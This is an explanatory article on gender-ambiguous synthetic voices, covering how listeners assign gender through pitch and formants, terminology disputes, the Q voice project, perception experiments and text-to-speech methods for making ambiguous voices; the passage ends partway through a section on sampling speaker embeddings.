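# Gender-ambiguous synthetic voices and the social identities listeners hear in them

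## What is a gender-ambiguous synthetic voice?

A gender-ambiguous synthetic voice is a computer-generated voice that blends feminine and masculine features, so listeners are unsure or disagree about its gender. Designers try out such voices in voice assistants, robots and game characters. Some want to offer users an option besides "male" and "female", and some hope to keep people from applying gender stereotypes to machines.

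Listeners readily disagree about the gender of such a voice. In the thesis *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, De Cet (2026) reports playing one such clip to a class of 37 students and asking how they perceived it. De Cet had told them nothing about the research and had left "ambiguous" off the list of answers. Some students classified the voice as masculine, some as feminine and some as something else, and De Cet writes that a room usually divides this way. This was a classroom activity with a single voice, and it doesn't show why the answers differed. Some students may have heard a definite man and others a definite woman, while others may have had no idea and guessed because they couldn't choose "ambiguous".

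### Speech without a speaker

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. In many current systems, one neural network converts the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech should have at each frequency over time. A second network, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. A system with several voices also needs a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents one speaker's voice. The networks learn from recordings of people speaking. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026), in *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, point out that two common training collections, LJ Speech and RyanSpeech, contain only the voices of cisgender women and men, people whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth.

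Text-to-speech (TTS) software reproduces social identity cues along with the words. A social identity cue is any feature from which a listener infers what kind of person is speaking. For example, an accent suggests a region or a class, and a slow, creaky delivery suggests age. Two acoustic features matter a great deal for gender. Fundamental frequency (F0) is the rate, in hertz, at which the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear it as pitch. Formants are the resonant frequencies of the throat and mouth. They fall as the vocal tract gets longer, and they shape a voice's timbre. A TTS voice has no vocal folds or throat, but its audio still has a pitch and formants. Sutton, Foulkes and colleagues, in *Voice as a Design Material*, found that researchers studying voice interfaces had paid little attention to how they sound beyond making the speech intelligible and natural.

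Listeners treat these cues as evidence about a speaker who does not exist. De Cet explains this by anthropomorphism, the habit of applying human categories to non-human things to make sense of them. De Cet also summarises experiments on how people picture robots from their voices. Mara and colleagues found that a human-like voice led people to imagine a robot with a nose or hair, while a less human-like voice led them to imagine one on wheels. McGinn and Torre found that people matched voices to particular robot bodies even when they could not understand what the voices were saying.

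Researchers use "gendering" to mean a listener or user assigning a gender to a voice, robot or assistant. People do not always gender machines the way they gender each other in conversation. They tend to assume a machine is male when nothing marks it otherwise, a tendency known as the masculine default. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites findings that people sometimes regard assistants with clearly female voices as neutral or as something different, which suggests that users may have gender categories specific to machines.

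### Ambiguous, neutral, non-binary

Half a dozen labels for these voices are used as if they were synonyms. In *Breaking the Binary*, a systematic review of the research, De Cet, Obaid and Torre (2025) sorted the labels into three groups.

"Gender-ambiguous" and "androgynous" describe a voice that mixes feminine and masculine features, so that its sound alone does not indicate the speaker's gender. The reviewers prefer "ambiguous" because "androgynous" also suggests physical appearance. "Gender-neutral", "genderless" and "gender-free" describe a voice meant to have no feminine or masculine features. "Non-binary" describes a voice made by, for or to represent people who are not exclusively men or women. The term refers to identity rather than sound, since a non-binary person may have a voice that every stranger hears as a man's, and an engineer can make an ambiguous voice using only recordings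 of men and women. The broader term "gender-expansive" covers people whose gender goes beyond the male-female binary, as well as voices and rating scales that allow for such genders. There is a separate dispute about which of these terms non-binary people want for a voice that represents them.

A designer can make a synthetic voice gender-ambiguous by combining cues that suggest different genders. Making it neutral would require removing those cues, which speech does not permit. Formants carry gender information, but they also distinguish one vowel from another. A designer can shift them, but a voice without them could not pronounce anything.

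In *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, Sutton (2020) objects to neutrality on other grounds. The paper responds to a 2019 UNESCO report on sexism in voice assistants and to the release that year of Q, a demonstration voice that its makers called genderless. Sutton worried that the timing made Q look like the remedy for the sexism UNESCO had described. Sutton's premise is that gender is not inherent in a voice; listeners assign it, using many cues of which sound is only one. If another part of an assistant's design leads people to think of a woman, a genderless sound is redundant. Sutton concludes that designers should speak of gender ambiguity rather than genderlessness, and should examine every element that might give the assistant a gender.

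Aşkın and colleagues, whom De Cet cites, found experimental support for the second step. They showed people an otherwise gender-neutral robot performing stereotypically gendered tasks, and the tasks were enough to make people assign it a gender. If listeners supply a voice's gender, as the first step holds, they also supply the ambiguity that Sutton's preferred term describes. De Cet accepts this and treats ambiguity as an outcome of how people hear and classify a voice. A designer can aim for ambiguity, but only listeners' responses can show whether a voice achieves it.

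Sutton's paper is a conceptual argument about design. It gives good reason to think that no designer can guarantee a genderless voice, but how often listeners choose a binary gender is an empirical question. Later writers have sometimes drawn a stronger conclusion from Sutton, that listeners will always pick "man" or "woman". *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a paper on how people personify assistants, cites Sutton for the claim that research shows people assign binary genders to ambiguous voices anyway. Mooshammer and Etzrodt then cite both papers as grounds for doubting that such voices are genderless. The students in De Cet's class who answered "something else" are a small piece of evidence that listeners don't always choose a binary gender.

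### How researchers have used the words

De Cet and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, the two databases that hold most research on human-computer interaction, between December 2023 and January 2024. They found 778 papers, or 742 after removing duplicates. They kept 62 after reading the abstracts and 38 after reading the full texts. Two reviewers then independently checked eight of the 38, chosen at random, after which the team dropped two more papers. The remaining 36 date from 2000 to 2024, with 14 from 2022 and 2023. The search missed papers in languages other than English and work outside the two databases, including much of phonetics, so the counts describe practices only in human-computer interaction research.

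Of the 36 papers reviewed, 19 used the term "gender-neutral", only 5 defined whatever term they used, and 12 studied the voice as a main variable. The reviewers' lists also show which papers fall into more than one of these groups.

| Label in the paper | Papers | Gave a definition | Voice a main variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Gender-ambiguous | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Androgynous | 3 | 0 | 1 |
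| Genderless | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-binary | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gender-free | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kawaii | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No label | 2 | 0 | 0 |

(Kawaii is the Japanese notion of cuteness, which researchers study in voices for its link with perceived age and gender.)

None of the 19 papers that called a voice gender-neutral explained what that meant, and in 16 of them the voice was incidental to a study of something else, such as how a robot should approach people. These papers used the label mainly to assure readers that gender would not affect the result. They applied it to both a shop robot's childlike voice and a feminine voice lowered from 168 to 153 hertz. Only about a third of the 36 studies reviewed evaluated the voice at all, so most relied on the researchers' own judgment of how it sounded. The reviewers measured four of the voices and found wide acoustic differences between them.

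The five definitions also differ from one another. Lopatovska and colleagues call a voice ambiguous when people perceive it as neither clearly feminine nor clearly masculine. Tolmeijer and colleagues call it ambiguous when different people would assign it different genders, and Jestin and colleagues add that listeners can be drawn towards hearing either gender in it. Torre and colleagues told participants that "ambiguous" meant neutral or androgynous, and kept a separate answer, "agender", for a voice that seems to have no gender. Yu and colleagues call speech gender-free when humans cannot recognise a gender in it.

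These definitions can classify the same voice differently. Suppose 100 people hear a clip, and 50 are certain it is a man and 50 are certain it is a woman. The voice is ambiguous by Tolmeijer's definition because listeners disagree, but not by Lopatovska's or Yu's, because every listener heard a clear gender. If all 100 are unsure, the voice is ambiguous by Lopatovska's and Yu's definitions but not by Tolmeijer's. The working definition at the head of this section includes both cases, so it is necessary to check whether each study's listeners were unsure or disagreed with one another.

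### Q

Q is the best known of these voices. Virtue, the advertising agency of Vice Media, launched it with Copenhagen Pride at the South by Southwest festival in Texas on 11 March 2019. The project was meant to attract publicity, and in the launch film the voice asks listeners to share it with Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its entry for an advertising award, Virtue (2019) reported a production budget of $3,000 and no media budget, and said that the team could not afford to build a working voice. The World Economic Forum's *This is what a genderless AI voice sounds like* (2019) described Q as "merely a creative project". At its launch, Q was an altered recording of a person, not a TTS voice.

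Virtue's claim that Q was the first gender-neutral voice for AI is doubtful. The oldest paper in the 2025 review, from 2000, used a commercial voice labelled gender-neutral in a study with aeroplane pilots. Another, from 2012, used a modulated human voice with the same label for a robot.

Accounts of how the team made Q differ. The sound designer, Nis Nørgaard, told Wired that the team had recorded two dozen people who identified as male, female, transgender or non-binary. He found merging the voices "too difficult" and instead altered one person's voice that already lay between masculine and feminine (Simon, 2019, *The Genderless Digital Voice the World Needs Right Now*). *Alexa, Are You Male or Female?*, a Reuters report on VOA, describes 22 speakers, all transgender or non-binary, while Dezeen's *Q is the world's first gender-neutral voice technology* describes five. *project q*, by Q's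 research advisor, Carpenter, describes six and says that engineers did blend their voices, but that survey respondents ultimately preferred a single modulated voice. The five or six may be a shortlist from the two dozen, but none of these accounts says so. They mostly agree that the final Q is one person's digitally altered voice.

The team aimed for a pitch of 145 to 175 hertz, and sources again differ on why. Reuters reports that Nørgaard worked from ranges of 85 to 180 hertz for men and 140 to 255 for women, and looked for a neutral zone where they overlap. Virtue puts men at 80 to 140 hertz and women at 175 to 220, so the neutral zone is a gap where neither usually speaks. The ranges that De Cet and colleagues give, 80 to 165 and 145 to 275 hertz, also overlap, which supports the first explanation. The team also changed the sharpness of "s" sounds and the length of vowels, according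 to Virtue's entry.

Accounts of Q's test results differ. Virtue states that a majority of 4,600 participants perceived Q as gender-neutral, whereas Carpenter and Reuters both report that only about half could not tell its gender and that the rest split evenly between male and female. Carpenter describes the respondents as people aged 25 to 40 in Denmark, the UK and Venezuela who defined themselves as non-binary. Simon and Dezeen describe a survey in Europe and mention no such restriction. According to Dezeen, participants rated each voice from one (male) to five (female), so a three could mean either that the voice sounded in between or that the listener could not tell. Reuters reports that more than 4,000 volunteers judged the finished voice, while Virtue says its 4,600 participants were spread over several versions. Carpenter calls the research goals exploratory, and the evidence is exploratory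 too. It makes it plausible that a human voice can leave many listeners undecided, but the figure of one half is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark for other voices.

Other gender-ambiguous voices followed Q. It inspired the one Lopatovska and colleagues used in their 2022 experiment, and Mooshammer and Etzrodt note that Apple has added an ambiguous option to the English version of Siri.

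## Which sounds make a listener hear a man, a woman or neither?

Listeners rarely mistake the sex of an ordinary adult speaker, so a designer who wants an ambiguous voice has to disrupt that judgement. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types*, listeners identified the speaker's sex correctly 99% of the time from a spoken paragraph and 95% of the time from a single vowel. A single vowel contains no words and almost no melody, so most of the information about sex must lie in its pitch and timbre.

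### How the body produces pitch and formants

Voiced speech starts as a buzz in the larynx. Air from the lungs pushes the vocal folds apart, they close again, and each cycle sends a pulse of air into the throat. F0 is the number of cycles per second. The buzz also has energy at whole-number multiples of F0, called harmonics, so a voice at 120 Hz has harmonics at 240 Hz, 360 Hz, 480 Hz and so on. The throat and mouth, which together form the vocal tract, filter the buzz by strengthening the harmonics near the formants and weakening the others. Phoneticians number the formants F1, F2, F3 and so on, starting from the lowest.

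Puberty separates men's and women's voices in both respects. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* (Cartei, Cowles and Reby, 2012) gives typical F0 values of about 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women. Testosterone enlarges the male larynx, and men's vocal folds are about 16 millimetres long, compared with 10 in women. Longer, heavier folds vibrate more slowly. The male larynx also drops lower in the neck, and men are on average 7% taller, so a man's vocal tract is about 18 centimetres long and a woman's about 15.

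*The interaction of glottal-pulse rate and vocal-tract length* (Smith and Patterson, 2005) uses shorter vocal-tract lengths, 15.5 centimetres for an average man and 13.2 for a woman of average size. The ratio of male to female length, which determines how far men's and women's formants differ, is similar in both pairs (1.20 and 1.17).

A simple model connects tract length to formants. It treats the tract as a straight tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Such a tube resonates when its length equals one quarter, three quarters or five quarters of a sound's wavelength, and so on. Frequency is the speed of sound divided by the wavelength, which gives:

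F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L

Here n is the formant's number, c is the speed of sound in the tract (about 35,000 centimetres per second) and L is the tract's length in centimetres. For an 18-centimetre tract, F1 is 35,000 / 72, or 486 Hz, F2 is three times F1, and F3 is five times F1. For a 15-centimetre tract, F1 is 35,000 / 60, or 583 Hz. Every formant of the shorter tract is 20% higher, because 18 / 15 = 1.2.

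The tube model suits the neutral vowel at the start of "about". In other vowels, the tongue and lips narrow the tube in places, which raises or lowers individual formants, but the average spacing between formants still depends mainly on the tube's length. When Cartei and colleagues recorded students reading separate words, the spacing averaged 1,022 Hz in men and 1,182 Hz in women, compared with 972 and 1,167 Hz from the tube formula.

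### Moving a voice to the middle

People hear pitch in ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 Hz sounds about as large as the step from 200 to 400 Hz. Each doubling of frequency is 12 semitones, and the distance between two frequencies f1 and f2 is 12·log2(f2/f1) semitones. A typical man's voice, at 120 Hz, and a typical woman's, at 200 Hz, are therefore 12·log2(200/120), or 8.8 semitones, apart. The midpoint, 4.4 semitones above 120 Hz, is 155 Hz, which is also the square root of 120 × 200.

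If a designer uses software that changes only pitch to raise a man's recording to 155 Hz and lower a woman's to the same pitch, the harmonics move in both recordings. The frequencies at which each vocal tract strengthens those harmonics do not change, because the tube formula does not include F0.

| Voice | F0 (Hz) | F1 (Hz) | F2 (Hz) | F3 (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical man | 120 | 486 | 1,458 | 2,431 |
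| Man's voice, pitch raised | 155 | 486 | 1,458 | 2,431 |
| Midway in pitch and formants | 155 | 533 | 1,598 | 2,663 |
| Woman's voice, pitch lowered | 155 | 583 | 1,750 | 2,917 |
| Typical woman | 200 | 583 | 1,750 | 2,917 |

The two pitch-shifted voices now have the same pitch, but their formants still differ by 20%, or 3.2 semitones. One has the timbre of an 18-centimetre vocal tract and the other that of a 15-centimetre tract. To make the timbre intermediate too, the designer would have to raise the man's formants by about 10% or lower the woman's by about 9%. Either change imitates a 16.4-centimetre tract.

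These figures are close to the settings researchers chose by ear when they disguised women's recordings as men's for *The own-voice benefit for word recognition in early bilinguals*. They adjusted each recording individually, and on average multiplied F0 by 0.62 and the formants by 0.81. The typical values above predict 0.60 and 0.83.

In *Perceptual Cue Weighting Is Influenced by the Listener's Gender and Subjective Evaluations*, researchers made 25 versions of one man's recording to find a gender-neutral voice, combining five pitch settings with five formant settings. Ten listeners placed each version on a slider between prototypical male and prototypical female. The version the researchers chose had an F0 of 154 Hz and formants raised by 10%. The chosen pitch is weak evidence of what sounds neutral, because the researchers had set the recording to 154 Hz before making the versions. The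 chosen formants are more informative, because the set also included the man's unaltered formants at that pitch.

Speakers who deliberately change their voices to sound more masculine or feminine shift both pitch and formant spacing, though not equally. Cartei and colleagues asked 17 men and 15 women to read aloud normally, then as femininely and as masculinely as they could. When the men read separate words in a feminine voice, their average pitch rose from 108 Hz to 152 Hz and their formant spacing widened from 1,022 to 1,080 Hz. In semitones, that covers about 55% of the distance to the women's normal pitch but only 38% of the distance to their normal formant spacing. Speakers can shorten the vocal tract somewhat by spreading the lips or raising the larynx, but anatomy limits the change in a way that doesn't apply to software.

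### Experiments that separate pitch from formants

Low pitch and low formants usually occur together in natural voices, so researchers cannot tell from recordings alone which cue listeners use. To separate the two, they change one by computer and keep the other constant.

In *Perception of Voice Gender*, Skuk and Schweinberger (2014) varied the features of voices by morphing, or blending two recordings in chosen proportions. They used syllables from two pairs of speakers, each a man and a woman. In one experiment, they shifted a single feature from male to female and held the others at values that an earlier test had shown to be androgynous. In the other, they shifted features in combination. Each experiment had sixteen listeners, who classified every voice as male or female.

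F0, heard as pitch, had the strongest effect of any single feature, followed by formants and then spectrum level, which describes how strong the sound is at each frequency. Morphing F0 and formants together changed the perceived gender as much as morphing every feature. Morphing formants and spectrum level together also had a large effect, even without a change in pitch. Skuk and Schweinberger concluded that pitch and vocal tract resonances have a comparable impact.

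Smith and Patterson had reached a similar result with a different method. They resynthesised five vowels from one adult man on grids of seven pitches and seven tract lengths. The first grid covered roughly the human range, with pitches from 80 to 400 Hz and tract lengths from 22.2 to 7.8 centimetres. The second went well beyond it, to voices that would belong to giants or tiny children. Eight listeners judged whether each vowel came from a man, woman, boy or girl. Within the normal range, pitch and tract length influenced the answers about equally. When Smith and Patterson paired a very low pitch with a very short tract, a combination hardly any human speaker has, tract length decided the answer.

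Neither cue would have been enough alone. Smith and Patterson calculated that listeners could reliably identify most men (below 155 Hz) and the higher-pitched girls (above 330 Hz) from pitch alone, and the taller men and the smaller girls from tract length alone. The 155 Hz boundary is also the midpoint calculated above, which is one reason designers find that region attractive. Just above 155 Hz, listeners can't tell from pitch alone whether the speaker is a man, a woman or a child.

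A newer experiment seems at first to show that formants matter more than pitch. Marchand Knight and Deroche (2026), in *Visual biases from cis and trans judges in evaluation of voices*, used recordings of 18 actors speaking and singing. They shifted the pitch up or down by three semitones for 181 listeners, and shifted the apparent vocal tract length by the same amount for another 237. Listeners rated each voice on a slider running through six voice types, from bass (1) to soprano (6). The higher-pitched versions scored 0.55 points above the lower-pitched ones, while the short-tract versions scored 1.04 points above the long-tract ones.

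However, the two versions of each recording were six semitones apart, which by the typical values above is about two thirds of the difference between a man's and a woman's pitch but nearly twice the difference between their formants. If ratings change in proportion to the shift, a shift equal to the full difference between a man and a woman would change them by about 0.8 points for pitch and 0.55 for tract length, so pitch rather than tract length would have the larger effect. The scale also measured voice type rather than gender, and a listener can hear a high voice and still be sure that it belongs to a man.

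The ratings also show that a voice keeps much of its original character when only one cue changes. The averages imply that tenors with shortened vocal tracts scored about 3.3 and altos with lengthened tracts about 4.2. A six-semitone swing should have given those tenors higher formants than the altos, but listeners still rated them lower, presumably because their pitch and other features had not changed. Transgender and non-binary listeners responded more strongly to the tract shift than cisgender listeners (1.13 points against 0.95), but both groups responded equally to pitch.

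### The weight of recent evidence

In *Voice gender diversity*, Rosi and McGettigan (2025) reviewed 45 studies from January 2020 to January 2025. Each study included at least one speaker who was not a cisgender man or woman, or a synthetic voice meant to resemble such a speaker. Rosi and McGettigan conclude that F0 is the strongest predictor of the gender listeners perceive and that formants also play a key role.

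Pitch may rank first partly because more studies measured it. Of the 38 studies with acoustic analyses, 35 measured average F0 and 22 measured formants. Thirty of the 45 studies included transgender women and only 13 included non-binary speakers, so the ranking rests mostly on speakers who had trained their voices to sound feminine or wanted them to. Most studies also asked listeners to rate voices on a single scale from male to female or masculine to feminine.

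Because the vocal folds do not vibrate in a whisper, whispered speech can show how listeners judge a voice without pitch. In an experiment that Rosi and McGettigan describe, Houle and colleagues recorded eight cisgender women, eight cisgender men and eight transfeminine speakers, and 105 listeners rated their words. Pitch (F0) predicted the ratings in ordinary speech, while the second formant (F2) became a key predictor in whispered speech, so listeners evidently use pitch when it is available but can judge a voice without it.

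Findings on formants in ordinary speech conflict. Hope and Lilley played gender-ambiguous synthetic voices to 20 cisgender and 20 gender-diverse listeners in 2020 and found that formants mattered most. Groll and colleagues resynthesised the voices of three transmasculine speakers for 20 listeners and found that pitch affected the ratings but formants did not. The two results may be compatible, because a cue's apparent importance depends on how much an experiment changes it, as the three-semitone shifts showed, and on the other cues in the voice. When a voice's pitch is already ambiguous, listeners may rely on formants instead. Three speakers are also too few to show that formants have no effect in general.

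### Intonation, breathiness and "s"

Intonation, the rise and fall of pitch over a sentence, has a smaller effect than average pitch. Earlier researchers found that listeners hear livelier pitch movement as more feminine. In the recordings of Cartei and colleagues, men used a narrower pitch range than women when reading sentences, but not when reading single words. Rosi and McGettigan found that intonation made only a small difference in most recent studies. The exception was a large Dutch dataset, in which the intonation of transgender speakers correlated moderately to strongly with ratings of masculinity and femininity. A designer therefore cannot make a clearly male or female voice ambiguous by flattening its intonation, but intonation may change how listeners hear a voice that is already close to the middle.

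A voice sounds breathy when the vocal folds do not close fully and air leaks between them as noise. Some listening experiments have found that breathiness makes a voice sound more feminine, and others have found no effect. When Skuk and Schweinberger morphed voices to change their aperiodicity, the noisy part of the voice, the perceived gender did not change systematically. But their listeners heard only syllables, and breathiness that is hard to notice in a syllable might affect perceived gender over a longer passage.

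A speaker makes the sound "s" without vibrating the vocal folds, by forcing air through a narrow gap behind the front teeth. The small space in front of the tongue sets the frequency of the hiss, and moving the tongue forward shrinks that space and makes the hiss sharper. English-speaking women on average produce a sharper "s" than men, which is why the team behind Q altered that sound.

Researchers have more evidence on how people produce "s" than on how much it affects perceived gender. According to Rosi and McGettigan's review, Houle and colleagues found that the average frequency of hissing sounds such as "s" differed between cisgender women, cisgender men and transfeminine speakers. Hope and Lilley tested perception indirectly by asking 48 cisgender and 31 gender-diverse listeners which of two words they had heard. The two groups perceived "s" and "sh" differently. These consonants also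 differ in the frequency of the hiss, so if a designer lowers an "s" too far, people start to hear "sh".

### Why size, age and sex are hard to tell apart

Pitch and formants also indicate how big and how old a speaker is. A short vocal tract may belong to a woman, a child or a small man. Smith and Patterson asked listeners to judge height as well as sex and age, on a seven-point scale from very short to very tall. With the pitch fixed at 61 Hz, shortening the tract from 26.8 to 6.5 centimetres lowered the average height rating from 6.2 to 1.7. Pitch had a weaker effect on height ratings, and none when the tract was at its shortest.

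Smith and Patterson also plotted the natural ranges of pitch and vocal-tract length for each group, using measurements from 1952. The women's range overlapped with all three others, the men's overlapped only with the women's, and the boys' lay almost entirely inside the girls'. Listeners answered "woman" for only 11% of the vowels, mostly in a small area in the middle of the plot, and answered "man" and "boy" for 36% each.

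A designer who aims for a voice between a man's and a woman's may produce one that sounds like a child's. Listeners mostly answered "boy" when a vowel combined a fairly low pitch with a short vocal tract, and lowering a woman's pitch without changing her formants moves her voice towards that combination. The risk may be smaller than these results suggest, because every vowel came from one man's recording, and Smith and Patterson expected more "woman" answers if the source had been a woman.

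Children's voices are hard to classify because the main anatomical differences between the sexes develop at puberty. Before then, boys and girls have similar F0 and vocal tracts of similar length. Adults can still often identify the sex of children as young as four from their voices.

In *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, Cartei and Reby (2013) recorded two boys and two girls aged eight reading seven short words. They set every voice to a constant pitch of 260 Hz and scaled the formants in steps of 2% to make 16 versions of each child's voice, which 252 students classified as male or female. As the formant spacing widened, the share of "female" answers rose gradually, with no sharp boundary between the categories. The students also rated the voices on a scale from "masculine boy" through "neutral" to "feminine girl", and these ratings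 moved steadily towards "feminine girl" as the spacing widened.

Listeners were equally likely to answer "male" or "female" when the formant spacing was about 1,300 Hz for the girls' recordings and about 1,400 Hz for the boys'. At 1,350 Hz, most listeners would therefore identify a child's sex correctly, even if the boys' and girls' recordings had the same pitch. Some other cue to the child's sex must have remained after the processing.

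Listeners probably hear a child's gender partly in how the child pronounces words. Barreda and Assmann (2021) found that average pitch and formants did not differ consistently between boys and girls, yet listeners could identify the gender of individual children well before reliable anatomical differences appear. They attribute much of this to gendered patterns of articulation, which children would have to learn from the people around them. Their results also suggest that listeners estimate age and gender together, so the same pitch can indicate different genders depending on how old the speaker seems. A synthetic voice trained on adult speakers would reproduce their articulation, which could still suggest a gender after a designer had set pitch and formants midway between typical male and female values.

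### Four synthetic voices measured

De Cet and colleagues asked developers for audio of the voices in their 2025 review and obtained samples of four: Sam, made by Danielescu and colleagues; Can_1 and Can_2, made by Torre and colleagues; and Mini, the voice of a robot called Haksh-E. All four spoke the same greeting from a robot tour guide.

The reviewers measured average pitch and several aspects of voice quality. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of a voice with its noise, and a low value suggests a breathy or harsh voice. H1–H2 is the difference in strength between the first two harmonics, and a high value suggests breathiness.

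| Voice | Average F0 (Hz) | Variation in F0 (standard deviation, Hz) | Harmonics-to-noise ratio (dB) | H1–H2 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 143 | 14 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Can_1 | 138 | 12 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| Can_2 | 158 | 35 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
| Mini | 249 | 22 | 17.7 | 3.7 |

De Cet and colleagues compared these values with the advice of voice teachers who help people sound more androgynous. The teachers recommend a middle position in pitch, resonance (dark to bright) and weight (heavy to light). For pitch, the reviewers suggest a target range of 125 to 185 Hz, centred on 155 Hz. Sam, Can_1 and Can_2 fall within this range, and Mini is far above it.

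The voices differed in the other two qualities, resonance and weight. The reviewers classed Sam's resonance as feminine and its weight as masculine, and Can_2's the other way round. They classed Can_1 as feminine on both and Mini as masculine on both. These labels are rough because the reviewers inferred resonance from H1–H2 and weight from the harmonics-to-noise ratio. H1–H2 mainly reflects how the vocal folds vibrate, whereas the brightness of a voice depends largely on its formants.

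They then tested the voices on 180 people in the UK, aged 18 to 72. Each person heard six ambiguous voices, including these four, and one male and one female voice as an attention check. Listeners rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed that each voice sounded feminine, masculine and ambiguous, after reading that "ambiguous" meant neutral or androgynous. Sam, Can_1 and Can_2 scored highest for ambiguity, with no statistically significant differences among them.

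The reviewers describe the three voices as equally ambiguous, but "about equally" would be more accurate. The difference between Can_2 and Sam narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), and the test they used assumes that different people judged each voice, which tends to hide small differences. Still, voices with quite different breathiness and pitch movement reached similar scores, so ambiguity does not seem to require one particular voice quality. The obvious feature that the three share and Mini lacks is a pitch near the middle, but four voices are too few to establish that pitch was the reason. The reviewers did not measure formants, so the three may also have shared a middling timbre or had quite different ones.

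## How are gender-ambiguous voices made?

The simplest way to get a gender-ambiguous voice is to choose an existing voice and label it neutral. In 12 of the 36 studies that De Cet and colleagues reviewed, researchers used a commercial or built-in voice, mostly without changing it. In nine, they adjusted the pitch, speed or other features of an artificial voice, and in six they altered a recording of a person. Only three teams built a new text-to-speech voice, and the remaining studies mixed methods or did not describe theirs. Two teams used Ivy, a voice from Amazon's speech service Polly, without changing it. Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024) excluded Ivy from their experiment in *Designing Robot Identity* because they classed it as a child's voice.

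### Shifting the pitch of a finished voice

The usual way to alter a finished voice is to change its pitch. Tolmeijer and colleagues, for example, lowered a female Google voice by three semitones. This multiplies the fundamental frequency (F0) by 2^(−3/12), or about 0.84, so a typical woman's pitch of 200 Hz would fall to 168 Hz, still above the 155 Hz midpoint between typical male and female pitches.

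Pitch shifting doesn't change the words, timing or pronunciation, but its effect on timbre depends on the software. Some pitch shifters hold the formants in place, so a woman's voice keeps its timbre at the lower pitch. Simpler ones scale every frequency, including the formants. A three-semitone drop then lowers a typical woman's first formant from 583 to 490 Hz, close to the typical man's 486 Hz. The same pitch shift can therefore produce a low voice with a female timbre or a fairly high voice with a male one.

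Dennler and colleagues tested how far pitch shifting can move a voice's perceived gender. They shifted each of Polly's six adult US English voices by a random amount, up to three semitones up or down. Each of 65 listeners in the United States heard all six voices and rated how feminine and how masculine they sounded. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score from −3 (masculine) to +3 (feminine).

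Perceived gender changed significantly with pitch for only one voice, Kendra. Its average gender rating was −0.97 at pitches of 116 to 128 Hz, 0.75 at 128 to 143 Hz and 2.27 at 143 to 164 Hz. Listeners found it about equally realistic and easy to understand in all three ranges. The researchers chose the boundaries between the ranges after looking at the data, which tends to exaggerate such differences, but the trend is large. Listeners heard Kendra as clearly feminine in the highest range, even though that range includes the 155 Hz midpoint. A pitch in the middle evidently does not make a voice ambiguous if its other features sound masculine or feminine.

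### Averaging two speakers

A text-to-speech network trained on several people produces a different voice for each speaker embedding. Because an embedding is a list of numbers, a developer can average a woman's with a man's and give the network the result. The network then produces speech with a timbre between the two, even though no one with that voice was ever recorded. Yu and colleagues combined feminine and masculine embeddings this way in 2022. They checked on a plot that the combined embeddings fell between the two groups, but did not ask listeners about the resulting voice.

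The following year, Székely, Gustafson and Torre, in *Prosody-controllable gender-ambiguous speech synthesis*, built a version that they did test on listeners. They used Tacotron 2, a neural network that converts text into a spectrogram, and added an embedding of only eight numbers. They trained it on 9.8 hours of speech from one woman and 9.8 hours from one man, taken from the LJ Speech and RyanSpeech collections. The embedding for a new voice is a weighted sum:

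e = w_f · e_female + w_m · e_male

The weights need not add up to 100%. One setting the team tested used 50% of the woman's embedding and 46% of the man's.

With averaging alone, the timbre could change with the pitch, so the voice might sound more male when its pitch fell at the end of a phrase. Low pitch in the training data came mostly from the man, and the network had learned to associate it with his timbre. To separate pitch from timbre, the team also gave the network each utterance's average pitch, scaled separately for each speaker. A low value now meant "low for this speaker" and occurred equally often for both speakers. A user could then raise or lower the pitch with less effect on the timbre. This pitch control is the "prosody control" in the paper's title. Prosody is the melody, rhythm and stress of speech.

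Székely and colleagues used a second network, a gender classifier trained on more than a thousand speakers, to find promising weights. It identified a speaker's gender correctly 99% of the time. The team synthesised 30 sentences at many combinations of weights and counted a combination as ambiguous if the classifier gave neither gender a probability above 0.6. The classifier had been trained only on clearly male and female speech, and it could not distinguish a steadily ambiguous voice from one that switched between male and female within a sentence. The team therefore used it only to choose candidates for a listening test.

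They recruited 35 native English speakers, two of whom failed attention checks. The listeners rated each sample from 1 (female) to 5 (male), with 3 labelled "ambiguous". The three chosen settings each averaged 2.7, compared with 1.2 for the woman's unmixed embedding and 4.8 for the man's. The median rating was also in the ambiguous range, so these averages did not come simply from half the listeners hearing a woman and half a man. Raising the pitch by 10% changed the ratings significantly, though they stayed in the ambiguous range, and lowering it by 10% made no significant difference.

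The test supports the method for this pair of speakers, but the team did not ask how natural the voice sounded. Székely and colleagues also caution that the source speakers' timbre may limit how ambiguous the voice can be.

### Sampling new speakers from an embedding space

A larger collection of speakers allows a developer to generate many different ambiguous voices. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices*, Markopoulos, Maniati and colleagues (2022) trained a Tacotron network on 1,391 hours of speech from 1,196 people in English, Korean, Spanish, German and French. Every speaker was labelled male or female. For each speaker, the network learned an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space. The researchers then had to find points in that space that would produce ambiguous voices.

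They began with principal component analysis, a method that replaces the original dimensions with new ones, ordered by how much the speakers vary along them. This concentrated the information about gender, which had been scattered over many of the original dimensions, in the first two new ones. In a plot of those two, a straight line separated the men from the women almost perfectly.

A point on the dividing line is not necessarily a good choice, because it may lie far from any real speaker, where the network has had little to learn from. The researchers therefore estimated how densely men (P_m) and women (P_f) occupied each part of the map and combined the two densities into a score for ambiguity:

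P_a = min(P_m, P_f)² / max(P_m, P_f)

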